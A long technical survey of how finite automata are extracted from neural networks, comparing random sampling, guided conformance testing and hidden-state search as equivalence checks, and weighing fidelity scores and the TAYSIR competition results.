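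They tested the mixture on 23 models of components from ASML's lithography machines, with 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 inputs. Each method had 50 runs per model, and each run could use up to 100 million input symbols. The mixture learned 12 models completely in at least 80% of runs, while the full randomised suite alone did so for 3. On 38 models of network protocols and 27 random machines, the gain was slight.

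For neural networks, the benefit probably depends on the alphabet. With two symbols, hardly anything can be left out. But in a bracket language, the 26 letters never change the state of a correct hypothesis, so the middle words could consist mostly of brackets.

A follow-up, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026), shortens test suites for systems in which every input after an error produces another error, like a connection that has closed. Test words can stop at the first error, and the shortened suite still exposes every wrong system of this kind that the full suite would expose. If the tester knows beforehand which inputs cause errors, the words can stop even earlier. In a small model of the TLS internet security protocol, this reduces a suite of seven words to one. Across the paper's benchmarks, the savings ranged from about a factor of ten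 with limited knowledge to several orders of magnitude with detailed knowledge.

A test suite could also stop at the first rejection when the network classifies sequences of actions, provided that no continuation can make an invalid sequence valid. But a trained network may break this rule by rejecting the start of a sequence and then accepting the whole sequence, and the suite would miss that error.

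All these measurements come from software and hardware, mostly modelled as Mealy machines, which give an output after every input symbol. Kocsis and colleagues have extended the W-method to other kinds of automaton, including weighted automata with integer weights. These are closer to the automata people extract from language models, although those usually have probabilities as weights.

### Guided testing against random sampling on neural networks

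In 2022 Edi Muškardin, Bernhard Aichernig, Ingo Pill and Martin Tappler compared the randomised W-method with random sampling on recurrent networks. They trained the networks on balanced brackets and on the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages over 0 and 1 long used as a benchmark. No Tomita grammar needs a DFA with more than five states. Every network reached 100% accuracy on its training and validation words.

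The four researchers ran L* in three ways that differed only in the equivalence check. The first used random sampling with the PAC formula, the second used Weiss and colleagues' search through hidden states, and the third used the randomised W-method, which the four researchers call model-guided testing. They allowed 500 seconds for each run on a Tomita network. The table shows how many states the final automata had.

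| Tomita grammar | Random sampling | Hidden-state search | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 318 | 11,975 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 33 |

L* never adds more states than it takes to match the network, so when runs on the same network end with different numbers of states, the largest automaton captures more real differences in the network's behaviour and the smaller ones must be wrong. For example, two states are enough for Tomita 1, the language of words that consist only of 1s, but an automaton that matches the network trained on it needs at least 46. On six of the seven grammars, guided testing showed that the automata from both other methods did not match the network.

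An automaton's size doesn't establish its accuracy, so Muškardin and his colleagues aren't justified in concluding that the largest automata are the most accurate. The number of states reflects how many differences L* has found, not how often the automaton agrees with the network, and repairing one disagreement can create others. The researchers could have settled the question by measuring each automaton's agreement with the network on a common set of words, but they compared sizes instead. An automaton with 15,084 states is also of little use as a diagram to read.

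The experiment on balanced brackets doesn't have this weakness, because it tested the finished automata directly. The random words had 4 to 20 symbols, with every length and every symbol equally likely, and the settings were ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Sampling found one disagreement after 8 words and another after 2,163. The hypothesis then passed a check that, by the formula, used 6,685 words. The randomised W-method then found six more disagreements, each after 15 to 354 words, with an average of 166.

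All six words contain three nested pairs of brackets, as in *((isr(t)u))*. They are 11 to 18 symbols long, so random sampling could have produced any of them. But only about one in 35,000 random 20-symbol words has exactly this bracket pattern, and the pattern is even rarer in shorter words. The randomised W-method is more likely to produce it because some access words open brackets and some endings close them.

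The researchers also tried a method designed for bracket languages. At each step it prefers symbols that change the state of the hypothesis, which here are nearly always brackets. It found six disagreements after 1 to 14 words each, or about 7 on average. Both guided methods also found errors in an automaton that had passed the hidden-state search. The randomised W-method took under five seconds per disagreement, and the bracket method took a few hundredths of a second.

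These results are consistent with the PAC guarantee. The sampled automaton may well disagree with the network on fewer than one in 1,000 random words, even though a guided search needs only 166 words to find a disagreement.

A separate pair of runs on a Tomita 3 network shows how the two methods differ. For each round, the table gives the size of the hypothesis and the reported number of tests until a disagreement appeared.

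| Round | Sampling: states | Sampling: tests | Guided: states | Guided: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | none found | 257 | 12 |
| 7 | – | – | 291 | 4 |
| 8 | – | – | 316 | 9 |
| 9 | – | – | 346 | 13 |
| 10 | – | – | 431 | end of run |

By round 3, both runs had reached the five-state DFA of the intended language. Any further disagreement therefore had to be a mistake by the network, which had made none on its training and validation words. Guided testing needed 1,428 tests to find the first mistake but never more than 124 to find each later one. The researchers attribute the drop to the states that the first mistake adds to the hypothesis, because the access words of these states lead straight into the region where the network makes mistakes. Random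 sampling does not benefit from the new states, so it had to start its search afresh each time.

The three large numbers for sampling do not fit the stated settings. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 6,685 words in round 3, so the check should have accepted the five-state automaton long before test 33,929. The published description uses the standard formula and gives no other settings for this run. An ε of about 0.0002 or less would explain the numbers. The numbers might also count symbols instead of words. Words have 12 symbols on average, so 33,929 symbols would make about 2,800 words, only about twice as many as guided testing needed in round 3. Under either explanation, sampling would still have needed well over a thousand words in rounds 4 and 5, compared with 11 and 124 for guided testing.

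The sizes also vary between runs. In the earlier table, sampling stopped at 5 states for Tomita 3 and guided testing reached 3,945, compared with 46 and 431 here. Part of guided testing's advantage on the Tomita grammars may come from word length. The networks were very accurate on words no longer than those in training, and an access word plus a middle word and an ending can exceed the 20-symbol limit used in sampling. Length cannot explain the advantage for brackets, where all six words were shorter than 20 symbols. Muškardin and his colleagues later used their approach to win the TAYSIR competition.

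### Nobody knows k

The W-method proves equivalence only if the network has at most k more states than the hypothesis, and nobody can say what k should be. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, say that even for ordinary devices there is typically no sensible way to keep the bound on the number of states small, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double it. A recurrent network stores its state in hundreds of real-valued variables, so at fixed precision the only obvious bound is enormous, like the 2^1600 states in the earlier example. If the network has learned to count brackets without limit, no finite k is large enough.

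For the Tomita networks, a small guess for k can be far too low. The intended DFA for Tomita 1 has two states, but a DFA that matches the network needs at least 46, so k must be at least 44. The suite for k = 44 has more than 100 trillion different words. If a tester chose k = 3 because the language is simple, the theorem's assumption would be false and the theorem would not apply.

Vaandrager and Melse replace the premise with a weaker one, that every state of the system lies within k symbols of an access word, however many states there are. The second step of the proof above needs only this assumption, since the number of states matters only in the first step. The same suite can therefore cover much larger systems. For a model of a TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, a suite with k = 2 covers systems with up to 9,309 states instead of 57. The 620 words for 5 states and two symbols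 cover systems with up to 47 states instead of 8.

Vaandrager and Melse prove that suites from the W-, Wp- and HSI-methods all have this wider coverage, but some smaller suites do not. One of these smaller suites has just five test words for a two-state model of a turnstile. They expose any wrong machine with up to three states but miss a faulty one with five, even though all its extra states are only one symbol away from an access word. The limit on states is almost certainly false for a neural network, so the larger suites are the better choice.

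The weaker assumption can still be false. A bracket network that has learned to count to 30 has states far beyond the reach of a hypothesis that counts to 5, and so does a network with a long hidden trigger word. Vaandrager and Melse point out that no finite suite can be complete without some such assumption, because a system may first differ from the hypothesis on a word longer than any in the suite.

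The suite is still useful as a way to search for mistakes, whether or not the premise holds. Its tests start from every known state, try what comes next and check whether the network reaches the state the hypothesis predicts. Kruger and colleagues found that even their reduced suites sped up learning when the underlying assumptions were false. In the experiments on neural networks, guided testing found a network's first mistake after at most about 7,000 words, whereas a proof for the simplest network would have required more than 100 trillion.

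If guided testing finds no disagreement between the automaton and the network, this neither proves them equivalent nor bounds how often they disagree under the distribution D. The formula for random sampling does apply to fresh, independent draws from the randomised W-method, but the resulting bound holds only for the distribution of words that the method generates from this hypothesis, which rarely matches the distribution of the network's inputs in use.

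Testers can combine the two approaches. They can use guided testing to find disagreements for L* until no more turn up, then check the final automaton on a fresh random sample from D.

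## Searching with the network's internal states

Random sampling and conformance testing use only the network's verdicts, not its hidden state. If two words leave a recurrent network in nearly the same hidden state, it will usually give them the same verdict after the same symbols are added to both. Weiss and colleagues use this to search for words on which the network and the automaton disagree. Their equivalence check groups similar hidden states, follows one member of each group, and skips most words that lead back to a group it has already explored.

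### How the search works

A hidden state with 100 numbers is a point in a space with 100 dimensions. The check divides this space into regions, here called cells, and treats each cell as a state of a rough automaton, the abstraction. The first hidden state to reach a cell represents the whole cell. If the network accepts at that hidden state, the cell is accepting. The check finds the cell's arrow for a symbol by feeding the symbol to the network from that hidden state and recording which cell the new hidden state falls in.

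Omlin and Giles, who published this construction in 1996, fixed the cells in advance. Weiss and colleagues instead start with one cell covering the whole space and split it only when the network's behaviour shows that it is too coarse.

The hypothesis from L* and the abstraction are two guesses about the same network, so if they differ, at least one of them is wrong. The check explores them in parallel. For each word, it records the network's hidden state, the cell, and the state that the hypothesis has reached. It doesn't extend a word that ends in a cell it has already explored. Two kinds of conflict can come up:

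- In a classification conflict, the network and the hypothesis give the current word different verdicts. The word is a disagreement, and L* receives it as a counterexample.
- In a clustering conflict, two words reach the same cell but different states of the hypothesis. L* never proposes two states that behave alike, so some ending leads one of these states to acceptance and the other to rejection. The abstraction gives both words the same verdict after that ending. The check therefore adds the ending to both words and runs the network on the results. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either one, L* receives that word. Otherwise the abstraction is at fault, and the check splits the cell.

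It is not a conflict if several cells correspond to one state of the hypothesis, because the abstraction may contain duplicates.

To split a cell, the check trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by as wide a margin as possible. Here it separates the hidden state that caused the conflict from those that reached the cell earlier. Each split adds one cell, and the exploration then restarts. The hypothesis passes when the exploration covers every cell without a conflict.

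The network that accepts every length except 1 shows how this works, and also how it can fail. Suppose L* has proposed the wrong two-state hypothesis, which accepts the even lengths. At first there is only one cell, so the empty word and *a* both fall into it, although they lead to different states of the hypothesis. The network's verdicts on the two words match the hypothesis, so the check splits the cell. The next word is *aa*, and what happens now depends on where its hidden state lies:

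- If it lies on the same side of the boundary as that of *a*, there is another clustering conflict and another split, which gives *aa* its own cell. The check then continues to *aaa*, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects.
- If it lies on the same side as that of the empty word, there is no conflict, because the hypothesis also puts these two words in one state. No unexplored cells remain, and the wrong hypothesis passes.

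### What a found disagreement and a pass guarantee

Every counterexample from this search is real, because the check runs the network on each word before passing that word to L*. Every split and every state of the final automaton therefore reflects a difference in how the network treats actual words. When researchers instead fix the cells in advance, a badly placed boundary can give the automaton states that correspond to nothing in the network's behaviour.

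A pass guarantees much less. Weiss and colleagues note that the hypothesis and the abstraction can converge without either being equivalent to the network. A cell can contain many hidden states, and the check follows the arrows from only one of them. A pass also gives no error bound like the ε of random sampling, because the check does not draw its words from a fixed distribution.

The search can also stop much too early, while the hypothesis and the abstraction are both tiny. Weiss and colleagues added two safeguards. First, the initial split is much larger than the later ones. It cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, which gives up to 1,024 cells. Second, before the check passes a hypothesis, it also tests it on either one accepted and one rejected example supplied by the user or a small random sample, such as 100 words of up to 10 symbols.

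Weiss and colleagues tested the safeguards on 180 recurrent networks, half LSTMs and half GRUs, trained on random languages whose smallest DFAs had 5 or 10 states. With the safeguards, whenever a group of networks had perfect test accuracy, the extracted automata agreed with them on all the random test words, which had up to 1,000 symbols. Without the safeguards, most automata had about two states, and average agreement fell to between 54% and 75%.

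Because the experiment removed both safeguards at once, it doesn't show how much of the success came from the 100 random words. They certainly contributed, since they produced the first disagreement on three of the seven Tomita grammars. Random sampling alone, with up to 1,000 words per check, also extracted all seven grammars correctly. It took about ten seconds per grammar, compared with less than one second for the search, so using the hidden states mainly saves time on languages this simple.

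### Balanced brackets

Balanced brackets are a harder test. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on words made from the 26 letters and two brackets, until both classified all of their roughly 44,600 training words correctly. They ran L* on each network twice, for up to 400 seconds, once with the hidden-state search and once with random sampling. For every hypothesis, the sampler tried up to 1,000 random words of length 1, then up to 1,000 of length 2, and so on until it found a disagreement. The table shows how often the resulting automata agreed with the networks on the training words, and the deepest nesting any hypothesis handled correctly.

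| Network | Agreement, search | Agreement, sampling | Depth, search | Depth, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

On the LSTM, the search first found *))* and then *(())*, *((()))* and so on, adding one pair of brackets each time. Each word took between 1.4 and 14 seconds to find. The sampler found only three disagreements. The last was *((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew*, which took 231.5 seconds to find.

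Most of the gap arises because counterexamples are rare among random words. Suppose the hypothesis handles brackets correctly up to four deep. The shortest balanced word that shows it is wrong has five opening brackets followed by five closing ones. This is the only balanced word of length 10 that is five deep, out of 28^10 (about 3 × 10^14) words of that length. Longer words leave room for letters between the brackets, but a random word of length 20 still has only about a one in 3.3 billion chance of being balanced and at least five deep. The sampler tried roughly 100 words per second, so it would need about a year to find one of that length.

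The search avoids these odds because letters don't change the information the network has to store about the brackets. If the hidden state stays in the same cell after a letter, the search doesn't extend that word. But an extra opening bracket can lead to a new cell, which the search then explores.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to random sampling, because this sampler started with the shortest words and ran out of time before it reached long ones. A random word of 100 symbols contains about seven brackets on average and has about a one in 5,700 chance of being balanced and at least five deep. A sampler that drew words of this length from the start could well have found a counterexample to the four-deep hypothesis within minutes, if the network still classified them correctly.

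Long disagreements, however, slow L* down. Weiss and colleagues saw this with a GRU trained to predict the next symbol in words with three kinds of bracket. They turned it into an acceptor by rejecting any word that contained a symbol to which the network gave too low a probability. When they sampled words of up to 100 symbols from the network's predictions, they found a 57-symbol disagreement in under a second, but L* then did not finish its next hypothesis within the 400-second limit. With the short disagreements produced by the hidden-state search, L* reached its 24th hypothesis in 128 seconds.

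Limiting the samples to 10 symbols made L* faster again, and it built 23 automata in the time allowed. But the last one accepted *]]]}*, which the network rejects.

On the original GRU, the search also found a mistake by the network itself, which accepted a deeply nested word with unbalanced brackets. The automaton that L* built from this word still vaguely resembled the earlier bracket counters, but it no longer accepted exactly the balanced words up to some fixed depth. The search can also miss disagreements on brackets, since guided testing without access to the network's internal states has found more of them in an automaton that had passed the search.

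### Email addresses

The email experiment shows that the search can find a network's mistakes even when L* cannot produce a useful automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 symbols, and it classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words correctly. They gave L* one valid address, *0@m.com*, to start from.

The hidden-state search then found seven more disagreements, each in 1.6 to 8 seconds. Three were mistakes by the network, which accepted *25.net*, *5x.nem* and *2hs.net* even though none contains an @. The other four, such as *@@y.net*, were mistakes by the hypothesis. In 400 seconds, random sampling found nothing beyond the address that L* had been given. Almost all random words are far from valid addresses, and only about one in a million ends in *.com* or *.net*.

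The search did not produce an automaton that describes the network. After 178 seconds L* proposed a hypothesis with 134 states, and it ran out of time while building the next one. The 134-state automaton classified the training words almost at random. The researchers suspect that no small DFA can represent what this network learned. A user would have learned within seconds that the network was unreliable, but would have had no usable automaton to model-check.

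In difficult cases like this, L* takes far more time than the equivalence check. Weiss and colleagues also extracted automata from 40 poorly trained networks, with test accuracies of 74% to 79%. An equivalence check took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in the runs limited to 1,000 seconds, L* spent at least 314 seconds on a single update of the hypothesis. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the size of the automata from 125 states to around 800, but improved agreement by only about five percentage points.

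### Simpler boundaries and later variants

Later work has mostly changed how the check divides the space. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace the support vector machine with a flat boundary that needs no training. If h₁ and h₂ are the two conflicting hidden states, the boundary passes through their midpoint at right angles to the line between them:

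(h₂ − h₁) · (x − (h₁ + h₂)/2) = 0

Every other hidden state x in the cell goes to the side of whichever of the two is closer.

The three researchers trained an LSTM and a GRU on each of 27 regular languages (the seven Tomita grammars and 20 others) and limited each extraction to ten seconds. The automaton matched the network on 100% of the test words, to two decimal places, for 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. Extraction took significantly longer when they used support vector machines instead. Starting from clusters of hidden states rather than a single cell saved no time, because computing the clusters took as long as the splits they avoided.

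The worst result was for the language of words whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. A DFA for this language needs 32 states, because it has to store the last five symbols. The LSTM had learned the language almost perfectly, but the extracted automaton had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of the words. For another LSTM the agreement was 94%, yet the automaton accepted only about a tenth of the words that the network accepted.

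These results are weaker evidence about hidden states than they seem. The check used by Wickramasinghe and colleagues goes through all words in order, apparently from the shortest, including those that return to a known cell. It stops when it is more than five symbols past the last counterexample, has made more than ten splits without finding a counterexample, or runs out of time. The test set was every word of up to 15 symbols, or up to 10 for languages with three symbols. With two symbols that is about 65,500 words, few enough to run a small network on all of them without looking at its hidden states. The researchers did not compare their method with such an exhaustive test.

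They also argue that stopping early did not affect correctness, since more disagreements were unlikely when no further counterexamples had been found. The experiments support this only up to the word lengths tested, so a network that made its first error on a word of 20 symbols would have received the same score.

Other researchers have adapted the search to networks that give each word a weight. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019), a counterexample is a word whose weights in the network and the automaton differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The search tries the most promising words first. It extends a word only if it has not yet tried enough other words that lead to nearby states of the automaton. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (December 2025), Wickramasinghe,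 Howe and Daviaud proposed using their splitting method for weighted automata as well, but have not yet implemented it.

### Access to the network and the trouble with clusters

The search requires reading the network's hidden state after any word. Testers often don't have this access, and those who can see only a model's outputs can't use the search.

The search also depends on the type of network. A recurrent network summarises the input so far in a fixed-length list of numbers, which the check can assign to a cell. A transformer keeps numbers for every position, so the list grows with the word. Da Silva and Yovine therefore used random sampling for transformers instead of a hidden-state search.

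A deeper objection is that nearby hidden states may not behave alike. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), using 1,350 recurrent networks trained on languages with known DFAs. They ran each network and its matching DFA on the same words, labelled each hidden state with the corresponding DFA state, and checked whether standard clustering methods grouped hidden states with the same label. The methods usually did, especially when the network was well trained. But the paper also cites earlier work in which clusters became unstable as words grew longer.

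This approach also has theoretical support. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to correspond to the language's automaton. The theorem does not cover networks that have learned a non-regular language, such as balanced brackets, or networks that make scattered mistakes.

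Clusters fixed in advance are nevertheless unreliable. Weiss and colleagues tried them on the 180 networks from the earlier experiment, sorting 5,000 hidden states from each into up to 31 clusters and keeping the best of seven automata. For GRUs trained on the five-state languages, the clusters worked about as well as the search. For LSTMs trained on the same languages, average agreement was 79% to 98% with the clusters and 99% to 100% with the search. The search does better because it can split a cell when two hidden states in it behave differently.

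The objection therefore applies only to passes. Any disagreement that the search finds is a word that the network and the automaton classify differently, however badly the cells match the network's behaviour. But a pass rests on the assumption that every hidden state in a cell behaves like the one the check followed. This assumption is weakest for a network that is right almost everywhere, because the hidden states behind its rare mistakes may lie among others that behave correctly. If the exploration never reaches one of those states, nothing causes the check to split the cell, and it misses the mistake.

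## Scores of agreement between automaton and network

A fidelity score measures how closely a hypothesis agrees with the network. Random sampling, test suites and the hidden-state search all reject a hypothesis at the first disagreement they find, but a score lets researchers compare two imperfect automata even when no DFA matches the network exactly. They can then decide how many extra states to accept for a better match.

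For example, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, extracted two automata from the same network. One had 200 states and disagreed with the network on about 12% of the test words. The other had 7,708 states and disagreed on 7.5%. Neither is equivalent to the network. The larger automaton has almost 39 times as many states but makes just over a third fewer errors, which is too small an improvement to justify the extra states for anyone who hopes to read the automaton.

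### Four scores on one example

Suppose a network is trained on Tomita 1, the language of words over the alphabet {0, 1} that contain only 1s. The network has learned the language almost correctly, but it accepts every word that begins with seven 1s. We can compare it with the two-state DFA for Tomita 1 and with a one-state automaton that rejects every word.

There are 2,047 words of up to ten symbols. The network accepts 22 of them, namely the seven words made of zero to six 1s and the 15 words that begin with seven 1s. The DFA accepts 11 of these 22 and no others.

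The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of words that the automaton and the network both accept or both reject. A tester can compute it separately for each word length, or for each class (the words the network accepts and those it rejects). Bounded-word equivalence is stricter because it requires agreement on every word up to some length.

| Score | Two-state DFA | Automaton that rejects everything |
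|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all words up to length 10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Agreement at length 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Agreement at length 3 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Agreement at length 7 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Agreement at length 10 | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Agreement on words the network accepts | 50% | 0% |
| Agreement on words the network rejects | 100% | 100% |
| Longest length with full agreement on all words so far | 7 | none |

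An automaton that rejects every word scores 98.9% because the network rejects nearly every word, even though such an automaton gives no information about which words the network accepts. Half of the 2,047 words have ten symbols, so the overall rate mostly reflects the longest words, where the two automata look alike. On all words up to length 20, both score 99.22%.

Averaging the agreement rates within each class gives the DFA 75% and the other automaton 50%, which is what any automaton that always gives the same answer would get. However, a tester who draws 1,000 random ten-symbol words can expect the network to accept only about eight, too few to measure agreement on accepted words reliably.

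Rates within a class also depend heavily on the maximum length. Of the words the network accepts, the DFA accepts all of those up to length 7, half of those up to length 10, and 0.13% of those up to length 20. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) addresses this problem for precision (the share of proposed words that are correct) and recall (the share of correct words that the model finds). In an infinite language, both are infinity divided by infinity. The words can be put in order and the share tracked as the list grows, but the share may never converge.

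The agreement rate can behave in the same way. An example is the earlier network that accepts every length except 1, compared with its wrong two-state hypothesis, this time over an alphabet of two symbols. Words of the maximum length make up about half of the total, and the network and hypothesis disagree on them only if that length is odd. The agreement rate is therefore close to two thirds when the maximum length is even and one third when it is odd. A fidelity score has no meaning until the tester has fixed a set of words or a distribution to draw them from.

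### Agreement up to a length and agreement on all words

Bounded-word equivalence avoids sampling error because the tester runs every word up to the length bound. In the example, it holds for the DFA up to length 7 and fails at length 8 on the word 11111110. However, the number of words grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. There are 5,461 words of up to six symbols with a four-symbol alphabet, but about 500 million with the 28 symbols of the bracket languages.

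If two DFAs with m and n states agree on every word of at most m + n − 2 symbols, they agree on all words. The network in the example behaves like a DFA with nine states, so a tester who knew this could check whether it always agrees with the two-state DFA by trying every word of up to nine symbols. For a trained network, nobody knows the number of states. Testers face the same obstacle when they choose k for the W-method.

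In *Tensorized Automata*, Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri (2026) used both kinds of test. Their system converts an automaton that describes a task into a compact set of matrices, which track an agent's progress on the task. In one version, a neural network learns part of the conversion. The researchers compared the matrices with the original automaton on every word of up to six symbols from a four-letter alphabet. Over three training runs, the learned version passed on 139 to 143 of 149 simple tasks, and on 114 or 115 of the 119 combined tasks that fitted into the matrices.

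They also joined pairs of automata and checked the result on all words, which a program can do because both sides are finite automata. Of 30 pairs joined by "and" that were certain to fit, 25 were exactly right, as were 29 of 30 pairs joined by "or". Only 6 of the 30 pairs that might have been too large were exactly right. The two tests used different tasks, so the lower pass rates do not show how many errors occur on words longer than six symbols. Such errors are possible because agreement up to length six proves equivalence only if the two DFAs have at most eight states in total, and some tasks in the paper need DFAs with more than 32.

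### Scores for networks that output probabilities

A language model gives a probability for each possible next symbol. An automaton can do the same if each of its states has a table of next-symbol probabilities. Two such models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the score has to measure how much they differ.

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) adapted L* to this setting. Their version treats two next-symbol probabilities as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance t, since otherwise almost every word would need its own state. They used two measures to score how well the resulting automata agreed with the networks.

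The word error rate is the share of positions at which the automaton and the network name different symbols as the most likely to come next. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares their rankings of the k likeliest symbols:

NDCG_k = [P(a₁)/log₂2 + … + P(a_k)/log₂(k+1)] / [P(b₁)/log₂2 + … + P(b_k)/log₂(k+1)]

Here a₁, …, a_k are the automaton's top symbols in order, b₁, …, b_k are the network's, and P is the network's probability for each symbol. The logarithms give the top places the most weight, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

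Both measures use only the order of the automaton's probabilities. Suppose the network gives *a* a probability of 0.51 and *b* 0.49. An automaton with 0.49 and 0.51 is almost exactly right, but it counts as an error in the word error rate and scores 0.991 on NDCG. An automaton with 0.99 and 0.01 gets a perfect score on both measures, even though its probability for *b* is far too low.

NDCG is also high for poor automata. If the two symbols have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, an automaton that always ranks them in the wrong order scores 0.83. In one of the experiments by Weiss and colleagues, the next-symbol probabilities depended on whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far were odd or even. An n-gram model cannot track this because it uses only the last few symbols. It got the most likely symbol wrong 18.9% of the time, yet its NDCG was 0.991.

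A network trained on SPiCe 1, an artificial data set from a sequence-prediction competition, gives a useful baseline:

| Model extracted from the SPiCe 1 network | Size | Word error rate | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, t = 0.1 | 1 state | 0.376 | 0.891 |
| Best n-gram models | 8,421 and 421 table entries | 0.337 | 0.897 |
| Automaton, t = 0.05 | 152 states | 0.093 | 0.971 |

The one-state automaton makes the same prediction whatever it has read, so an automaton can reach an NDCG of 0.891 without using the context. It also passed its equivalence check, which used up to 500 samples. SPiCe 1 has 20 symbols, whose probabilities average about 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.1 is wide enough to hide most differences between contexts. Halving the tolerance gave an automaton with 152 states and a quarter as many errors.

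On six harder networks, n-gram tables with at least tens of thousands of entries clearly outperformed the method's automata, which had about 5,000 states, by the same scores.

Scores for single steps can miss errors that build up over a word. If the network gives every symbol of a 20-symbol word a probability of 0.5 and the automaton gives each 0.6, every step is within a tolerance of 0.1, but the automaton's probability for the whole word is about 38 times the network's.

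Mean squared error and L1 distance compare the probabilities of whole words. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the network's and the automaton's probabilities for the test words. Long words have tiny probabilities, so their squared errors are negligible. If the network gives a word a probability of one in a million and the automaton gives it one in a billion, the automaton is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the squared error is about 10⁻¹².

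The L1 distance between the network's distribution P and the automaton's distribution Q is the sum of |P(w) − Q(w)| over all words w. It ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of words. If the distance is 0.02, the automaton's probability of producing a forbidden word is within 0.01 of the network's. This makes L1 distance the most informative of the four measures, but it does not depend on what the words mean, and it gives little weight to differences that follow a rare beginning. If the two models behave completely differently after a beginning with probability one in a million, this adds at most 0.000002 to the distance. A tester also cannot compute the sum directly, because there are infinitely many words.

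### The TAYSIR competition

The 2023 TAYSIR competition ranked extraction methods by their fidelity to 21 networks. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *TAYSIR Competition* that the organisers trained more than 10,000 networks and left out those from which a simple clustering method extracted a near-perfect model. Track 1 had eleven networks that accept or reject words. Seven had learned artificial regular languages, two had learned context-free languages, and two had been trained to tell enzymes from other proteins. The ten networks in Track 2 assign probabilities to words from artificial sources, natural language, software and biology.

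Entrants in the TAYSIR competition received each network and the words that the organisers had used to validate it. The organisers compared every entry's output with the network's on secret test words, even where they knew the true answer. The competition's website, *Transformers+RNN*, calls the Track 1 measure accuracy, although it is a fidelity score. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted models, over 700 in total.

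The overall score, for which lower is better, combined fidelity with simplicity:

score = ½ × error + ¼ × (memory ÷ network's memory) + ¼ × (time ÷ network's time)

In Track 1 the error was the share of test words on which the entry and the network disagreed. In Track 2 it was the mean squared error multiplied by a million. According to TAYSIR's *User Manual* (2023), the organisers did this partly to make the numbers readable.

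Because half of the score measures memory and speed, a less faithful model could win. On dataset 2 of Track 1, an entry that got one word in 100,000 wrong beat two entries that got none wrong, mainly because it used less memory. This memory advantage meant little, because even a model that always gave the same answer used about 120 megabytes in software overhead, and Eyraud and colleagues found that this amount varied with the version of the libraries.

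The results also seem to include a real automaton that rejects every word. On dataset 9, the team kawa_yo had an error of 0.0725840 and the organisers' own baseline model had 0.9274160. These numbers add up to exactly 1, as they would if one model rejected every word and the other accepted every word. The two errors also add up to exactly 1 on dataset 11, and they are identical on dataset 10. The team therefore very probably submitted models that gave the same answer for every word. On dataset 9, the team's model came second, ahead of a model with less than half its error, because it used less memory and time.

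The winners, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, had or tied for the lowest error on ten of the eleven Track 1 datasets and came first on nine of the ten in Track 2. They used the guided testing that had already beaten random sampling on the Tomita grammars, with the validation words as extra tests. On some datasets they replaced L* with a related algorithm, KV, which adds one state per round, so a user can stop it at any size. On datasets 9 to 11, where the networks had not learned a regular language, they stopped after 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds, with errors of 0.7%, 1.5% and 0.8%.

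Muškardin and colleagues could compare a fidelity score with a stronger check on two datasets. For dataset 6, they extracted an 18-state DFA that was almost perfect on the hidden test words. They report its error as 0.0002%, but the figure in the organisers' table is 0.00002, which is 0.002%, or two words in 100,000. (Other error rates in the report are fractions with a stray percent sign, so the 7.5% for the 7,708-state automaton appears as 0.075%.) When they tested this DFA more intensively, they found many counterexamples, and the hypothesis grew substantially. They suspect that the network had learned a regular language but doesn't follow it on every word.

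For dataset 2, an eight-state DFA agreed with the network on every hidden test word. A stronger check led to a ten-state DFA, so the smaller one must be wrong about some words. If the test words were 100,000 independent draws from one distribution, the perfect score would show with 99% confidence only that the disagreement rate under that distribution is below about one in 22,000.

Dataset 1 shows why testers should compute the score on words that were not used in the extraction. The 7,708-state DFA agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation words, which had been used to test the automaton as it was built, but it was wrong on 7.5% of the hidden words.

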